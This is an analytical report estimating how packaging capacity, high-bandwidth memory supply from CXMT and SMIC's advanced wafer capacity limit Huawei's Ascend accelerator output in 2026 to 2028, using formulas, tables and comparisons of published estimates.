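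More packaging capacity is coming, but slowly. TrendForce's *Chinese Advanced Packaging Firms Kicks-Start a New Round of Capacity Expansion* (2026) counts nearly ten projects announced between May and July 2026, worth almost 40 billion yuan. Yicai's *China's Biggest Chip Packaging Firm JCET Soars on USD1.2 Billion Expansion* (2026) describes one of the larger ones, a 7.8 billion yuan JCET plant in Shanghai. According to TrendForce, that plant will not start production until the second half of 2028. SJ Semiconductor began building two more plants in May and June 2026, at a combined cost of 19.8 billion yuan.

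Materials may limit packaging more than factories do. SJ Semiconductor's revenue from multi-die packaging grew by only 2.6% in the first half of 2026, and the company says core materials for it were in short supply in China. It doesn't name the materials, but TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) says the worldwide CoWoS shortage has spread to substrates and packaging materials.

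That growth seems low given Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei's output will nearly double in 2026. But much of the increase could come late in the year, when the 950DT enters production, and the 950PR may not need 2.5D packaging. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of volume. Chen and Li note, for example, that some customers supply their own interposers, which probably lowers what SJ Semiconductor charges per package. Still, flat revenue during an AI boom suggests that something other than demand is limiting the company, which could just as easily be a shortage of memory as of substrates.

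Packaging probably does not limit Huawei's accelerator output in 2026, though the evidence is thin. A packaging shortage is more likely in 2027 and early 2028. If memory supply and die yields both improve before the new plants open, Huawei could have enough logic dies and memory for more accelerators than Chinese packagers can assemble. Epoch AI acknowledges this possibility and says its production figures would then be upper bounds.

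## Matching logic dies with high-bandwidth memory

Every Ascend with HBM needs both logic dies and memory stacks, so whichever runs out first sets the number that Huawei can finish:

$$A = P \times \min\left(\frac{L}{d},\ \frac{M}{m}\right)$$

As before, $A$ is the number of accelerators finished per year, $P$ is packaging yield and $d$ is the number of logic dies per accelerator. $L$ is the year's supply of good logic dies, $M$ is the year's supply of good HBM stacks and $m$ is the number of stacks per accelerator.

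Suppose SMIC starts 20,000 wafers a month for the 910C at a die yield of 20%. Each wafer supplies 8 pairs of good dies, so a year's wafers supply 1.92 million pairs. If Huawei has 2 million HBM stacks and each 910C takes eight, it can assemble only 250,000 accelerators, and the other 1.67 million pairs go into storage. SMIC could have made the dies for those 250,000 with about 2,600 wafer starts a month. A die yield of 40% would reduce that to about 1,300 a month, but a better yield wouldn't increase the number of accelerators.

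Huawei can use the stored dies when more memory arrives, as it did with the dies it got from TSMC. But an estimate of a year's output based only on logic wafers can be several times too high.

### How much memory each Ascend takes

The 910C has eight 16 GB memory stacks. The 950DT has four larger stacks and comes in 96 GB and 144 GB versions. Epoch AI infers that the smaller version uses stacks of eight DRAM dies and the larger one stacks of twelve, because Huawei lists the same bandwidth for both. A 144 GB version with one dead stack would instead have 108 GB and a quarter less bandwidth. Eight-die stacks are easier to make, so Epoch AI expects the 950DTs of 2026 to be the 96 GB version.

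Different kinds of HBM stack aren't interchangeable, so the memory limit has to be worked out separately for each product. Most of the foreign stacks Huawei stockpiled are 16 GB HBM2E, an older generation. The 950DT needs at least 24 GB per stack and the speed of HBM3 or better, so the old stacks are useful only for the 910C and its predecessor.

### From a DRAM wafer to a stack

A memory maker builds DRAM dies on a 300 mm wafer, much as a foundry builds logic dies. For HBM it also etches thousands of tiny holes through each die and fills them with metal, so that signals can pass from one layer to the next. It then thins the wafer, cuts it up and stacks the good dies on a base die that connects them to the accelerator. One bad layer can spoil a whole stack. For an eight-high stack, the number of good stacks from each memory wafer is

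$$\frac{G_m \times Y_m \times Y_s}{8}$$

where $G_m$ is gross DRAM dies per wafer, $Y_m$ is the share of those dies that work, and $Y_s$ is stacking yield, the share of finished stacks that work.

This estimate assumes a die of about 120 mm², since an HBM stack is roughly 11 mm on a side. The formula used for logic dies then gives 528 dies per wafer. CXMT's die could well be somewhat larger or smaller. The estimate also excludes base dies, which would reduce the number of stacks by about a ninth if they came from the same wafers.

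The only published figures that separate the two yields come from a small Hungarian hardware site. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026) gives CXMT an overall yield of 20%, with 30% for the wafer stage and 70% for the later stages. The article's wording is garbled, but its figures are at least roughly consistent, since 30% times 70% is 21%. At these yields, a wafer has about 158 working dies, enough for nearly 20 stacks, of which about 14 work.

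A stacking yield of 70% means each of the eight layers has about a 95.6% chance of being stacked successfully. At the same rate, only 59% of twelve-high stacks would work. The 144 GB version of the 950DT has 1.5 times the memory of the 96 GB version but would use about 1.8 times as many DRAM wafers.

Most sources give only a combined yield, which is the wafer yield multiplied by the stacking yield. A memory wafer supplies about 16 good stacks at a combined yield of 25%, 26 at 40% and 46 at 70%. The table shows how many memory wafers are needed per logic wafer. Packaging yield does not affect this ratio, because a failed package wastes both its logic and its memory.

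| Accelerator | Logic defects per cm² | Stacks per logic wafer | Memory wafers at 25% yield | At 40% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.24 | 64 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.14 | 128 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Ascend 950DT, 96 GB | 0.24 | 108 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Ascend 950DT, 96 GB | 0.14 | 164 | 9.9 | 6.2 | 3.5 |

The 910C rows are probably a little high, since a 16 GB stack can use smaller dies. In every row, though, an accelerator with HBM needs more memory wafers than logic wafers. The mismatch grows as SMIC gets more good dies from each logic wafer, because those dies need more HBM stacks.

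### Thirteen million foreign stacks

China got round this for two years by using foreign memory. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks between those dates.

Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks went to Huawei, and calculates that those left over at the start of 2026 were enough for 280,000 910Cs. It also estimates that using smuggled memory in some of the 2025 chips saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000. That makes 430,000 910Cs in 2026. To make all their logic at a 20% die yield, SMIC would need about 6,000 wafer starts a month.

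That memory is a stockpile Huawei can use only once, so it shouldn't be included in any estimate of what China can make year after year. Patel and colleagues expected it to run out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, writing later, expects it to run out in 2026.

### CXMT starts making HBM3E

After the stockpile, the main legal source is CXMT. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* first reported that the company was making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3. In late October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited two sources who put CXMT's yield at 20% to 30%, against about 70% at the South Korean market leader SK Hynix. CXMT was going ahead anyway because Chinese chip designers couldn't get enough memory. It had sent customers a standard design and a second one with changes meant to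 raise the yield.

The news in early December was better, but yield estimates differed. 林 (2026), in *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期*, relays a Morgan Stanley report that CXMT began mass production in November at a yield of about 40% and aims for 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027. Two days earlier, the Japanese bank Nomura had put the yield at only about 25% after final testing.

The two banks may be describing different stages. If 40% is the share of DRAM dies that work and 70% of stacks then survive, the combined yield is 28%, close to Nomura's figure. Nothing in the coverage confirms this, but Nomura's figure is the only one tied to a specific stage, and it is the safer one for counting usable stacks. Low initial yields aren't unusual. According to 快科技's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026), Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly had yields of 10% to 20% when they began making HBM3E in 2024.

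Speed could also be a problem. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. The 950DT needs 1 terabyte a second from each of its four stacks. Standard HBM3 provides about 0.8, and HBM3E is supposed to provide 1.2. If CXMT's stacks run closer to 0.8, Huawei will have to accept a slower 950DT or throw out the slower stacks, which would lower the usable yield again.

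CXMT isn't short of DRAM wafers. Nomura estimates it will have capacity for about 350,000 a month at the end of 2026, and Patel and colleagues think that less than half of its capacity could supply tens of millions of HBM stacks a year. But in September 2025 it hadn't installed the tools to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. Stacking is also behind schedule. 장 (2026), in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*, reports that the opening of a 17.1 billion yuan HBM packaging plant in Shanghai has slipped from mid-2026 to the end of the year. CXMT also has a commercial reason to go slowly, because the world is short of ordinary DRAM, and CXMT can turn wafers into saleable DRAM much more easily than into saleable HBM.

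### Why 30,000 wafers a month isn't 360,000 a year

Forecasts of China's HBM supply for 2026 differ widely. Patel and colleagues expected 2 million stacks from CXMT. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives about 2.2 million, enough for 250,000 to 400,000 910Cs. At eight stacks each, 2.2 million would supply 275,000 910Cs, so the top of that range looks too high. Erich Grunewald forecasts 7 million stacks.

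Much of that spread could come from timing. Epoch AI uses projections by SemiAnalysis, Patel's research firm, in which CXMT's wafer starts for HBM grow from 5,000 a month in late 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI treats each figure as the rate in the last month of the year, so its total for 2026 is below the 360,000 wafers that 12 months at 30,000 would give. It also allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the accelerator. Together, the two adjustments cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from domestic memory to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

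The 30,000 appears to be a year-end figure. SemiAnalysis's estimates imply that it is 8.6% of CXMT's DRAM capacity, which puts total capacity at about 349,000 wafers a month, almost exactly Nomura's figure for the end of the year.

In a simple version of the calculation, CXMT's monthly wafer starts rise in a straight line between year-ends, from zero at the beginning of 2025. Accelerators finished in 2026 contain memory from wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. In the first five of those months, it started about 20,000 wafers. Over the next seven, it started another 86,000 as the rate climbed from 5,000 to about 19,600 a month.

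| Year of finished accelerators | CXMT's HBM wafer starts a month at year-end | Year-end rate × 12 | Wafers that arrive in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30,000 | 360,000 | 106,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 660,000 | 385,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 1,200,000 | 726,000 |

The reduction for 2026 is a factor of 3.4, close to Epoch AI's four. At a combined yield of 30%, 360,000 wafers would supply 7.1 million stacks and 106,000 would supply 2.1 million. Grunewald may have reached 7 million some other way, but a forecaster who skipped the timing adjustments would get about the same number.

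The adjustment shrinks in later years because CXMT's output grows more slowly in percentage terms. It is also sensitive to the delay. Tom's Hardware reports a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes six months to turn a wafer into chips and that packaging and assembly take two more. If memory also took eight months, only 63,000 wafers would arrive in time for 2026. If logic takes eight months and memory takes five, Huawei has to order the logic for a December accelerator in April, three months before CXMT starts the memory wafers. CXMT's yield seems to be changing so fast that some mismatch between logic and memory is almost certain.

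Epoch AI's forecast also provides a rough check on the assumed die size. It expects CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, to supply enough memory for about 240,000 950DTs in 2026. At an 80% packaging yield, those would require 1.2 million stacks. Epoch AI allocates Huawei 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, which it estimates at a tenth of CXMT's. Together, these equal 85% of CXMT's output. Applied to the 106,000 wafers, that is about 90,000 wafers, or 13 stacks per wafer. With 528 dies per wafer, the combined yield would be 20%, the bottom of the range that Reuters' sources gave.

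### How many logic wafers the memory can use

The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many wafers' worth of logic dies can go into finished accelerators. Any wafers SMIC makes beyond that limit only add to the stock of stored dies.

| HBM stacks a year | 910Cs assembled | Logic wafer starts a month | 950DTs assembled | Logic wafer starts a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 250,000 | 2,600 | 500,000 | 1,500 |
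| 7 million | 875,000 | 9,100 | 1.75 million | 5,400 |

These counts assume 0.24 defects per cm² and don't subtract packaging losses. At a 75% packaging yield, 2 million stacks are enough for about 188,000 working 910Cs or 375,000 working 950DTs. Matching even Grunewald's 7 million stacks would take only 5,400 logic wafers a month, if they all suited the 950DT.

The next table does the same for Huawei's share of domestic memory in each year, assuming all of it goes into 96 GB 950DTs. It uses Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei's share of CXMT's output will fall from 75% in 2026 to 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028, because Cambricon, Alibaba and others will want more of it.

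| Year | Memory wafers a month for Huawei | Logic wafers a month at 25% memory yield | At 40% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 7,500 | 1,100 | 1,800 | 3,200 |
| 2027 | 25,700 | 3,900 | 6,300 | 11,000 |
| 2028 | 45,400 | 6,900 | 11,100 | 19,400 |

The first column of results is the realistic one for 2026. In 2027, a yield of 40% looks possible and would let Huawei use about 6,300 logic wafers a month. Morgan Stanley is much less optimistic. According to 林, it estimates that China's 2027 output of HBM3E will be enough for about 800,000 accelerators across all Chinese designers. If all of them were 950DTs, they would need 3,300 logic wafers a month. SemiAnalysis's wafer projections would give 1.9 million accelerators at Morgan Stanley's 40% yield.

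Other companies' accelerators may use more stacks than the 950DT, which would explain part of the gap. Limited stacking capacity may explain some of it too, since DRAM dies must be stacked to make HBM and CXMT's Shanghai plant is late. The 6,300 figure is therefore better treated as a ceiling, and roughly 3,000 to 4,000 is more likely.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM. If those chips need as much silicon per unit of computing power as the 950, that would take about 8,000 logic wafers a month, which is towards the lower end of the range in the table.

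### Chips that do without HBM

Huawei's main way around the HBM shortage in 2026 is to sell an accelerator, the 950PR, that uses ordinary memory instead. Epoch AI thinks this memory is close to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones, and possibly a custom version from CXMT. In early 2026, CXMT was making plenty of LPDDR but very little HBM. Huawei reportedly plans to ship 750,000 950PRs in 2026, half of all the Ascends that Epoch AI expects that year. Their logic dies would take about 3,100 wafer starts a month at 0.24 defects per cm².

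The 950PR's memory is only 40% as fast as the 950DT's, so Huawei has aimed the chip at prefill, the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt. The chip can process many prompt tokens at once, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it fetches. In the next stage, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time and has to read its parameters from memory for each one, so slow memory reduces performance much more. Huawei can keep its scarce HBM for the 950DTs that handle decode.

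A year earlier, Patel and colleagues had dismissed the idea, saying slower memory wasn't suitable for leading models trained with modern reinforcement learning or for large-scale inference. Their point about reinforcement learning is strong, since much of that work is decode. The objection is weaker for inference, provided that Huawei has enough 950DTs to pair with the 950PRs. A country that made only 950PRs would have a large total of H100-equivalents, but its chips would be poorly suited to training and serving frontier models. Huawei doesn't seem to see slower memory as a long-term answer either, because its published roadmap through 2029 has no further chips like the 950PR.

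### Smuggled stacks

Estimates of how much HBM is smuggled into China are close to guesswork. Patel and colleagues described a scheme in which two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached. They believe it stopped after they exposed it, because the companies' revenues returned to normal. Epoch AI thinks some smuggling continues. It treats the distributors' revenue above a baseline as smuggled memory, converts that to gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte, and assigns 80% to Huawei. The result for 2026 is enough memory for 80,000 950DTs, an estimate Epoch AI calls highly speculative.

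That method's result depends heavily on the price of memory, which Reuters' sources said can be several times higher than usual through unofficial channels. At $45 per gigabyte instead of $15, the same revenue would buy enough memory for only about 27,000 950DTs, rather than 80,000. At either price, smuggling adds less than CXMT does in 2026. Even 80,000 950DTs would take only about 330 logic wafer starts a month.

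### Less memory per chip, and the return of the logic limit

Huawei could also make its HBM go further by putting less of it in each accelerator. It is already doing this with the 96 GB version of the 950DT, which needs 32 DRAM dies instead of 48. Nvidia is under the same pressure. Its upcoming Rubin Ultra was first reported to have 1 TB of memory, but according to more recent reports, the company is considering configurations as small as 192 GB.

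If Huawei halved the 950DT's memory to two stacks, the same memory supply would fill twice as many packages, and usable logic wafers would double from 6,300 to 12,600 a month in the 40% case for 2027. But each chip would have only 48 GB of memory and 2 TB/s of bandwidth, so a large model would need to spread over more chips and would lose time on traffic between them. This would suit frontier-scale training poorly, because Ascend clusters already struggle with communication there. It would make more sense for chips that serve small models.

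Each of these changes uses more logic silicon per gigabyte of memory, which Epoch AI notes could move the bottleneck from memory back to SMIC's wafers. The same would happen if memory became plentiful. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month, 30% of them for HBM, and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. If silicon per unit of compute stayed at the 950's level, producing 12 million would take about 100,000 logic wafer starts a month at 0.24 defects per cm², or 64,000 at 0.14. A denser process would probably reduce this by then, but SMIC would still have to supply more than ten times as many Ascend wafers as can be matched with domestic HBM in 2027.

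## SMIC's reported advanced capacity and the share open to AI chips

SMIC doesn't publish its 7nm-class capacity. Outside estimates for the end of 2025 and the start of 2026 range from under 20,000 to about 50,000 wafers a month. Phone processors and other products use part of that capacity. A reasonable range for AI chips finished in 2026 is 10,000 to 20,000 wafers a month.

### What SMIC discloses

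SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) reports revenue of $9.33 billion, utilisation of 93.5% and sales equivalent to about 4.3 million 300 mm wafers. It breaks down wafer revenue by wafer size, region and use, but not by process. Phones accounted for 23% of wafer revenue, and computers and tablets for 15%. AI and data-centre chips have no separate category, so Ascend dies could be counted under computers or elsewhere. SMIC lists no research projects below 28nm, although outsiders have taken apart chips it made on far denser processes.

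SMIC has good reason to keep quiet about its advanced chip production. In 2020 the United States put it on the Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology, and CSIS says its use of American equipment to make 7nm chips is already illegal.

SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Its total capacity grew by about 9,000 wafers a month (300 mm equivalent) in three months, and utilisation reached 97.3%, up from 95.8% a year earlier (文, 2026, *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布*). With its fabs nearly full, SMIC can make more AI chips only by adding equipment or taking wafers from another product.

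SMIC may be moving advanced wafers from phone chips to AI accelerators. 凤凰网 calculates that SMIC's revenue from phone chips fell by about 10% over the year to the third quarter, while its revenue from computer and tablet chips rose by about 60%. Such a shift could produce that pattern, but so could a weak phone market and strong sales of ordinary computer chips.

SMIC says its largest customer provided 8.0% of its revenue in 2025, or about $746 million. CSIS calls Huawei SMIC's most important customer. If Huawei appears in the accounts as one customer and bought 20,000 7nm wafers a month all year, it paid at most $3,100 for each. At 30,000 a month, it paid at most $2,070 for each, about the same as SMIC's average price for a 300 mm wafer across all its processes, most of which are much older and cheaper. So Huawei probably either buys through several companies or took well under 30,000 advanced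 wafers a month in 2025. The next four customers averaged about 7% of revenue each, so several of them could be linked to Huawei, but the accounts don't identify them.

### The outside estimates

CSIS's industry sources said in early 2025 that SMIC was making about 20,000 7nm wafers a month and aimed to reach 50,000 by the end of the year. Other Chinese firms were to supply the etching, deposition and inspection tools that SMIC lacked. SiEn, Pensun and Huawei's own fab in Dongguan had been able to buy American equipment that SMIC couldn't. SiEn and Pensun had told their suppliers they would use it only for chips less advanced than 14nm, and they never used some of it. Huawei arranged to move the tools to SN2, SMIC's 7nm fab in Shanghai, in a deal that closed in the first quarter of 2025.

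Once SN2 had the tools, floor space was the next limit. SMIC had previously indicated that SN2 and SN1, its 14nm fab, could together handle 85,000 wafers a month, split evenly, which would give SN2 about 42,500. CSIS couldn't tell whether SMIC had found a way to fit more capacity into SN2 or would make some 7nm chips at SN1.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC's capacity for 7nm and denser chips would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this estimate conservative. The investment bank Jefferies put the 2025 figure at nearly 50,000.

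In February 2026, TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) relayed a much lower number from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which reported that all of China was making fewer than 20,000 wafers a month of 7nm and 5nm-class chips. The reported goal was 100,000 within one to two years. Some of Nikkei's sources also described a goal of adding a further 500,000 by 2030.

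UBS, a Swiss bank, puts a broader group of fabs at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 or more for 2026. Tom's Hardware, which quotes the UBS client note in *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*, says these figures cover processes at 22/28nm and below.

| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS's sources | Early 2025 | SMIC, 7nm | About 20,000, with 50,000 targeted for the end of 2025 |
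| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | SMIC, 7nm and denser | 45,000 at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei's sources | February 2026 | All China, 7nm and 5nm-class | Under 20,000, with a goal of 100,000 in one to two years |
| UBS | Early 2026 | Several Chinese fabs, 22/28nm and below | 30,000 to 50,000 for 2025, 50,000 to 60,000 or more for 2026 |

Reports from later in 2026 describe scarce capacity but give no wafer counts. In July, Liang and Li reported that 15 chip designers were competing for SMIC's 7nm capacity. In August, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reported that SMIC was raising its prices.

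### Why the estimates differ

The UBS range of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers can't be used to estimate 7nm capacity. The note refers to "combined capacity expansion", which sounds more like the amount added each year than total capacity. Tom's Hardware instead treats the range as the number of wafers that China can already process, and infers that SMIC's 7nm lines must handle considerably fewer.

UBS's figure for 2027 supports that reading. Its sources say China is aiming for 150,000 to 160,000 wafers a month by the end of that year. If the earlier figures are additions, China would add 80,000 to 110,000 over 2025 and 2026 and need at most another 80,000 in 2027. If they are totals, it would have to add about 100,000 in 2027 alone, nearly tripling its capacity. Totals that low would also be surprising for a group that includes 28nm. Caixin Global (2025) reports that SMIC's Beijing subsidiary SMNC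 has a capacity of over 70,000 wafers a month on processes from 65nm to 24nm, though it doesn't give the share at the denser end.

Nikkei's figure is less than half of Patel and colleagues' estimate, even though it covers all of China rather than SMIC alone. Other companies were making very few 7nm wafers, so Nikkei's figure should have been only slightly higher.

Idle capacity seems unlikely to explain the gap. Producing fewer than 20,000 wafers from a capacity of 45,000 would mean utilisation below about 44%, and SMIC had little apparent reason to leave its scarcest lines more than half idle when its fabs as a whole were running above 90%.

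The time each wafer spends in the fab explains a little more of the gap. Suppose SMIC expanded steadily from 20,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 45,000 a year later. If a wafer takes six months, those finished at the end of February 2026 were started at the end of August 2025, when capacity was about 36,700 a month. At 95% utilisation, February's output would have been about 35,000 wafers, still far above Nikkei's figure.

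Unfinished production lines might account for much of the rest. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, told investors in early 2026 that the company had bought some key equipment in advance but might not yet have the supporting equipment. He warned that the tools might not form working production lines that year, Tom's Hardware reports. He didn't say which processes the tools were for. If some were for 7nm, an estimate based on equipment purchases would include capacity that can't yet process wafers.

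Nikkei's sources may also have had outdated information. Their figure is almost the same as the one CSIS reported in early 2025, when the tools from the other fabs were just starting to arrive. If both figures are right, the 2025 expansion added almost no capacity.

The growth in SMIC's total capacity can be used to check the size of that expansion. TrendForce reports that SMIC added about 111,000 8-inch equivalents a month in 2025, or roughly 49,000 300 mm wafers, across all processes. Expanding 7nm capacity from 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month would have taken about half of that growth, and reaching 50,000 would have taken about three fifths. These shares look high because SMIC was also filling new fabs for older processes. They aren't impossible, particularly if SMIC converted 14nm lines to 7nm, which would raise 7nm capacity without adding to the total.

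TrendForce's *SMIC 1H25 Net Profit Rises 35.6%, 7nm Capacity Reportedly to Double* (August 2025) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper report that SMIC's 7nm capacity would double in 2026. Capacity would reach 40,000 by the end of that year if SMIC started from 20,000, or 90,000 if it started from 45,000. Because 90,000 is more than SN1 and SN2 can hold together and far above Patel and colleagues' 60,000, the report is easier to believe if SMIC started from a low base.

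An estimate of around 30,000 fits the evidence on working capacity at the end of 2025 better than 20,000 or 45,000. This is a judgement, since no source gives that figure, so it is safest to calculate with both 20,000 and 45,000.

### How fast capacity can grow

Zhao expected SMIC to add capacity for about 40,000 wafers (300 mm) a month in 2026, across all processes. By the end of September it had added about 25,700, including about 8,000 in the second quarter, according to the trade site AnySilicon. To meet Zhao's forecast, SMIC would have to add about 14,000 more in the last quarter, much more than it added in any recent quarter.

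Patel and colleagues' projection for 2026 requires 15,000 wafers of the year's new capacity to go to advanced chips, which is plausible given that SMIC added 25,700 in nine months. The target Nikkei reported is much harder to meet. To grow from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a month in two years at Zhao's pace, SMIC would have to use all its new capacity for 7nm-class chips. The target also exceeds the combined 85,000 limit for SN1 and SN2, so China would need more fabs.

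Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. SMIC South, the subsidiary that runs SMIC's 14nm and denser lines, is to receive $7.78 billion from a state investment fund and six state-owned banks. TrendForce's *SMIC Announced Two Massive Capital Investment* (2026) says most of this will go on technology and on expanding capacity despite the limits on equipment. SMIC as a whole spent $8.1 billion on capital investment in 2025, when it added 49,000 wafers a month of capacity. At that average cost, the new money would add about 47,000 more. The true number is probably well below that, even if SMIC can get the tools, because advanced lines put each wafer through more steps and so cost more per wafer of capacity.

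The 2030 goal of an extra 500,000 wafers a month roughly equals all of SMIC's current capacity, including its oldest processes. Asia Business Daily's *Nikkei Asia* attributes the goal to one source, whereas two sources gave Nikkei the 100,000 figure. Meeting the goal would require adding about 100,000 wafers a month of capacity each year for five years, two to three times SMIC's recent growth across all processes. It is better treated as an ambition than included in a forecast.

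Zhao expects shortages to continue. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) quotes him describing an industry view that capacity will be severely short in 2027 and into the middle or second half of 2028. Chips for computing could stay scarce after that. His remarks are weak evidence about 7nm because he was talking about the foundry industry in general, and the AI-related products he named were power-management, memory and controller chips, which SMIC makes on older processes.

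### Hua Hong and the Huawei-linked fabs

The Hua Hong Group's reported 7nm-class line, at its subsidiary Huali, is expected to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. If that means 5,000, the line would add a ninth to Patel and colleagues' 2025 figure for SMIC, or a quarter to Nikkei's national figure.

Sources disagree about whether Hua Hong can make 7nm-class chips yet. James still called SMIC China's only 7nm-class foundry in August. Tom's Hardware described Hua Hong as expanding at 28nm and 22nm, with technical help from Huawei. These accounts could all be right if Huali has working 7nm samples but little production. A new line tends to have poor yields, so Huali's first few thousand wafers will supply fewer working accelerators than the same number from SMIC. If Huali starts those wafers in December 2026, most of the chips will be ready in the second half of 2027.

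Huawei's own network of fabs is the largest unknown. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They cite reports that its fabs could together produce more than SMIC in 2026.

That looks very unlikely for advanced logic. TrendForce, again relaying Nikkei, describes PengXinWei, one of the Huawei-linked companies, as a base for research and pilot production. Another, Dongguan Guangmao, was aiming for chips more advanced than 10nm but had no reported output. The reports that Patel and colleagues cite may have included fabs for memory and older chips, which would make the comparison with SMIC much less surprising.

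Some of the tools SMIC received in early 2025 came from Huawei's Dongguan fab, so adding SMIC's expanded capacity to an estimate for Huawei based on everything it has bought would count those tools twice. For 2026, a reasonable allowance for all producers other than SMIC is a few thousand wafers a month, most of which will come too late to supply accelerators that year.

### Who else wants the wafers

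As CSIS points out, Huawei also needs 7nm-class wafers for phones, laptops, servers and telecoms equipment, and SMIC has other customers.

Phone processors are probably the largest competing use of this capacity. The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 mm², so by the formula used for the Ascend dies, a wafer holds 449 of them. At a 60% yield, the middle of CSIS's range for SMIC's phone chips, 269 of them work. Every 10 million phone processors a year therefore take about 3,100 wafer starts a month. Forty million a year, a plausible number for a company of Huawei's size, would take 12,400. Those wafer starts could instead supply about 890,000 Ascend 910Cs or 3 million Ascend 950s a year, assuming 0.24 defects per cm² and a packaging yield of 75%.

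SMIC's accounts suggest an upper limit on the number of advanced wafers it makes for phone chips. 凤凰网 puts SMIC's phone-chip revenue at about $440 million in the third quarter of 2026. If an advanced wafer sells for about $9,000, or four times SMIC's average wafer price (a guess), that revenue would pay for about 16,000 advanced wafers a month. The true number must be lower at that price, because some of the revenue came from power-management chips and other simple parts made on older processes. A lower price per advanced wafer would raise the limit.

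If phones need a fairly fixed number of wafers, the share left for AI chips depends on SMIC's total capacity. With 12,400 wafers a month going to phones, a total of 20,000 leaves 7,600 for everything else, while a total of 45,000 leaves 32,600. The second total is 2.25 times the first, but the remainder is more than four times as large. Disagreement about SMIC's total capacity therefore leads to proportionally larger disagreement about how many wafers are available for AI chips.

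Huawei could choose to make fewer phone chips. Patel and colleagues see no strategic reason for it to make so many, since Oppo and Xiaomi can still get chips made by TSMC and China wouldn't run out of phones. But TSMC won't knowingly make chips for Huawei, so Huawei would lose phone sales to its rivals. It would also be cutting back a product that yields well and earns more per wafer. Huawei may accept these losses if the government insists or if accelerators become profitable enough. The recent fall in SMIC's phone revenue would fit such a change.

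AI systems also need server processors and network switches. If SMIC had to make these for Huawei too, they could require additional silicon equal to 25% to 40% of that in each Ascend 950. Accelerators would then get only about 70% to 80% of the wafers set aside for AI systems.

Cambricon and the other Chinese designers compete with Huawei for the remaining capacity. This makes little difference to a national estimate, since their accelerators also add to China's computing power, but an estimate of Huawei's production has to subtract the capacity they use. CSIS's sources say Huawei has the most leverage over SMIC, because of its size as a customer and its standing with the government, and can limit how much capacity its competitors get. Liang and Li's 15 designers may therefore be left with a rather small share.

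Wafers on the advanced lines aren't fully interchangeable either. The Ascend 950 uses N+3, the same process as the Kirin 9030, so Huawei's newest phones compete with its newest accelerators for wafers. None of the published estimates breaks down SMIC's advanced capacity by process.

Patel and colleagues expected Ascend to need at most 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month, which is 44% of their capacity figure for the end of 2025 and a third of their figure for 2026. They say this would supply "millions of Ascend die per month", but that can't be right for the 910C. A wafer holds about 80 of its dies, so 20,000 wafers hold about 1.6 million, including defective ones. At a 20% yield, that many wafers a month would supply about 3.8 million good dies a year, so Patel and colleagues probably meant "per year".

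A 50% share for AI chips is a reasonable assumption. At a capacity of 45,000 wafers a month, it leaves 22,500 for other uses. Phones might take 12,400 of these, leaving 10,100 for laptops, telecoms equipment and other customers. At a capacity of 20,000, only 10,000 would be left, and Huawei would have to cut phone production even if phones took all of them.

### From December's capacity to a year's wafers

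Capacity forecasts for SMIC need the same two adjustments as those for CXMT's memory wafers, one for growth during the year and one for production time. Patel and colleagues forecast 60,000 wafers a month for 2026 but don't say for which month. Their figure of 45,000 is for the end of 2025, so the 60,000 is probably for the end of 2026. If SMIC expands steadily between the two dates, it starts an average of 52,500 wafers a month during 2026. That is 630,000 for the year, compared with 720,000 if it started 60,000 every month.

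Many of those wafers won't become accelerators until 2027. JP Morgan estimates that turning a wafer into a finished accelerator takes eight months in all, so accelerators finished in 2026 come from wafers that SMIC started between May 2025 and April 2026.

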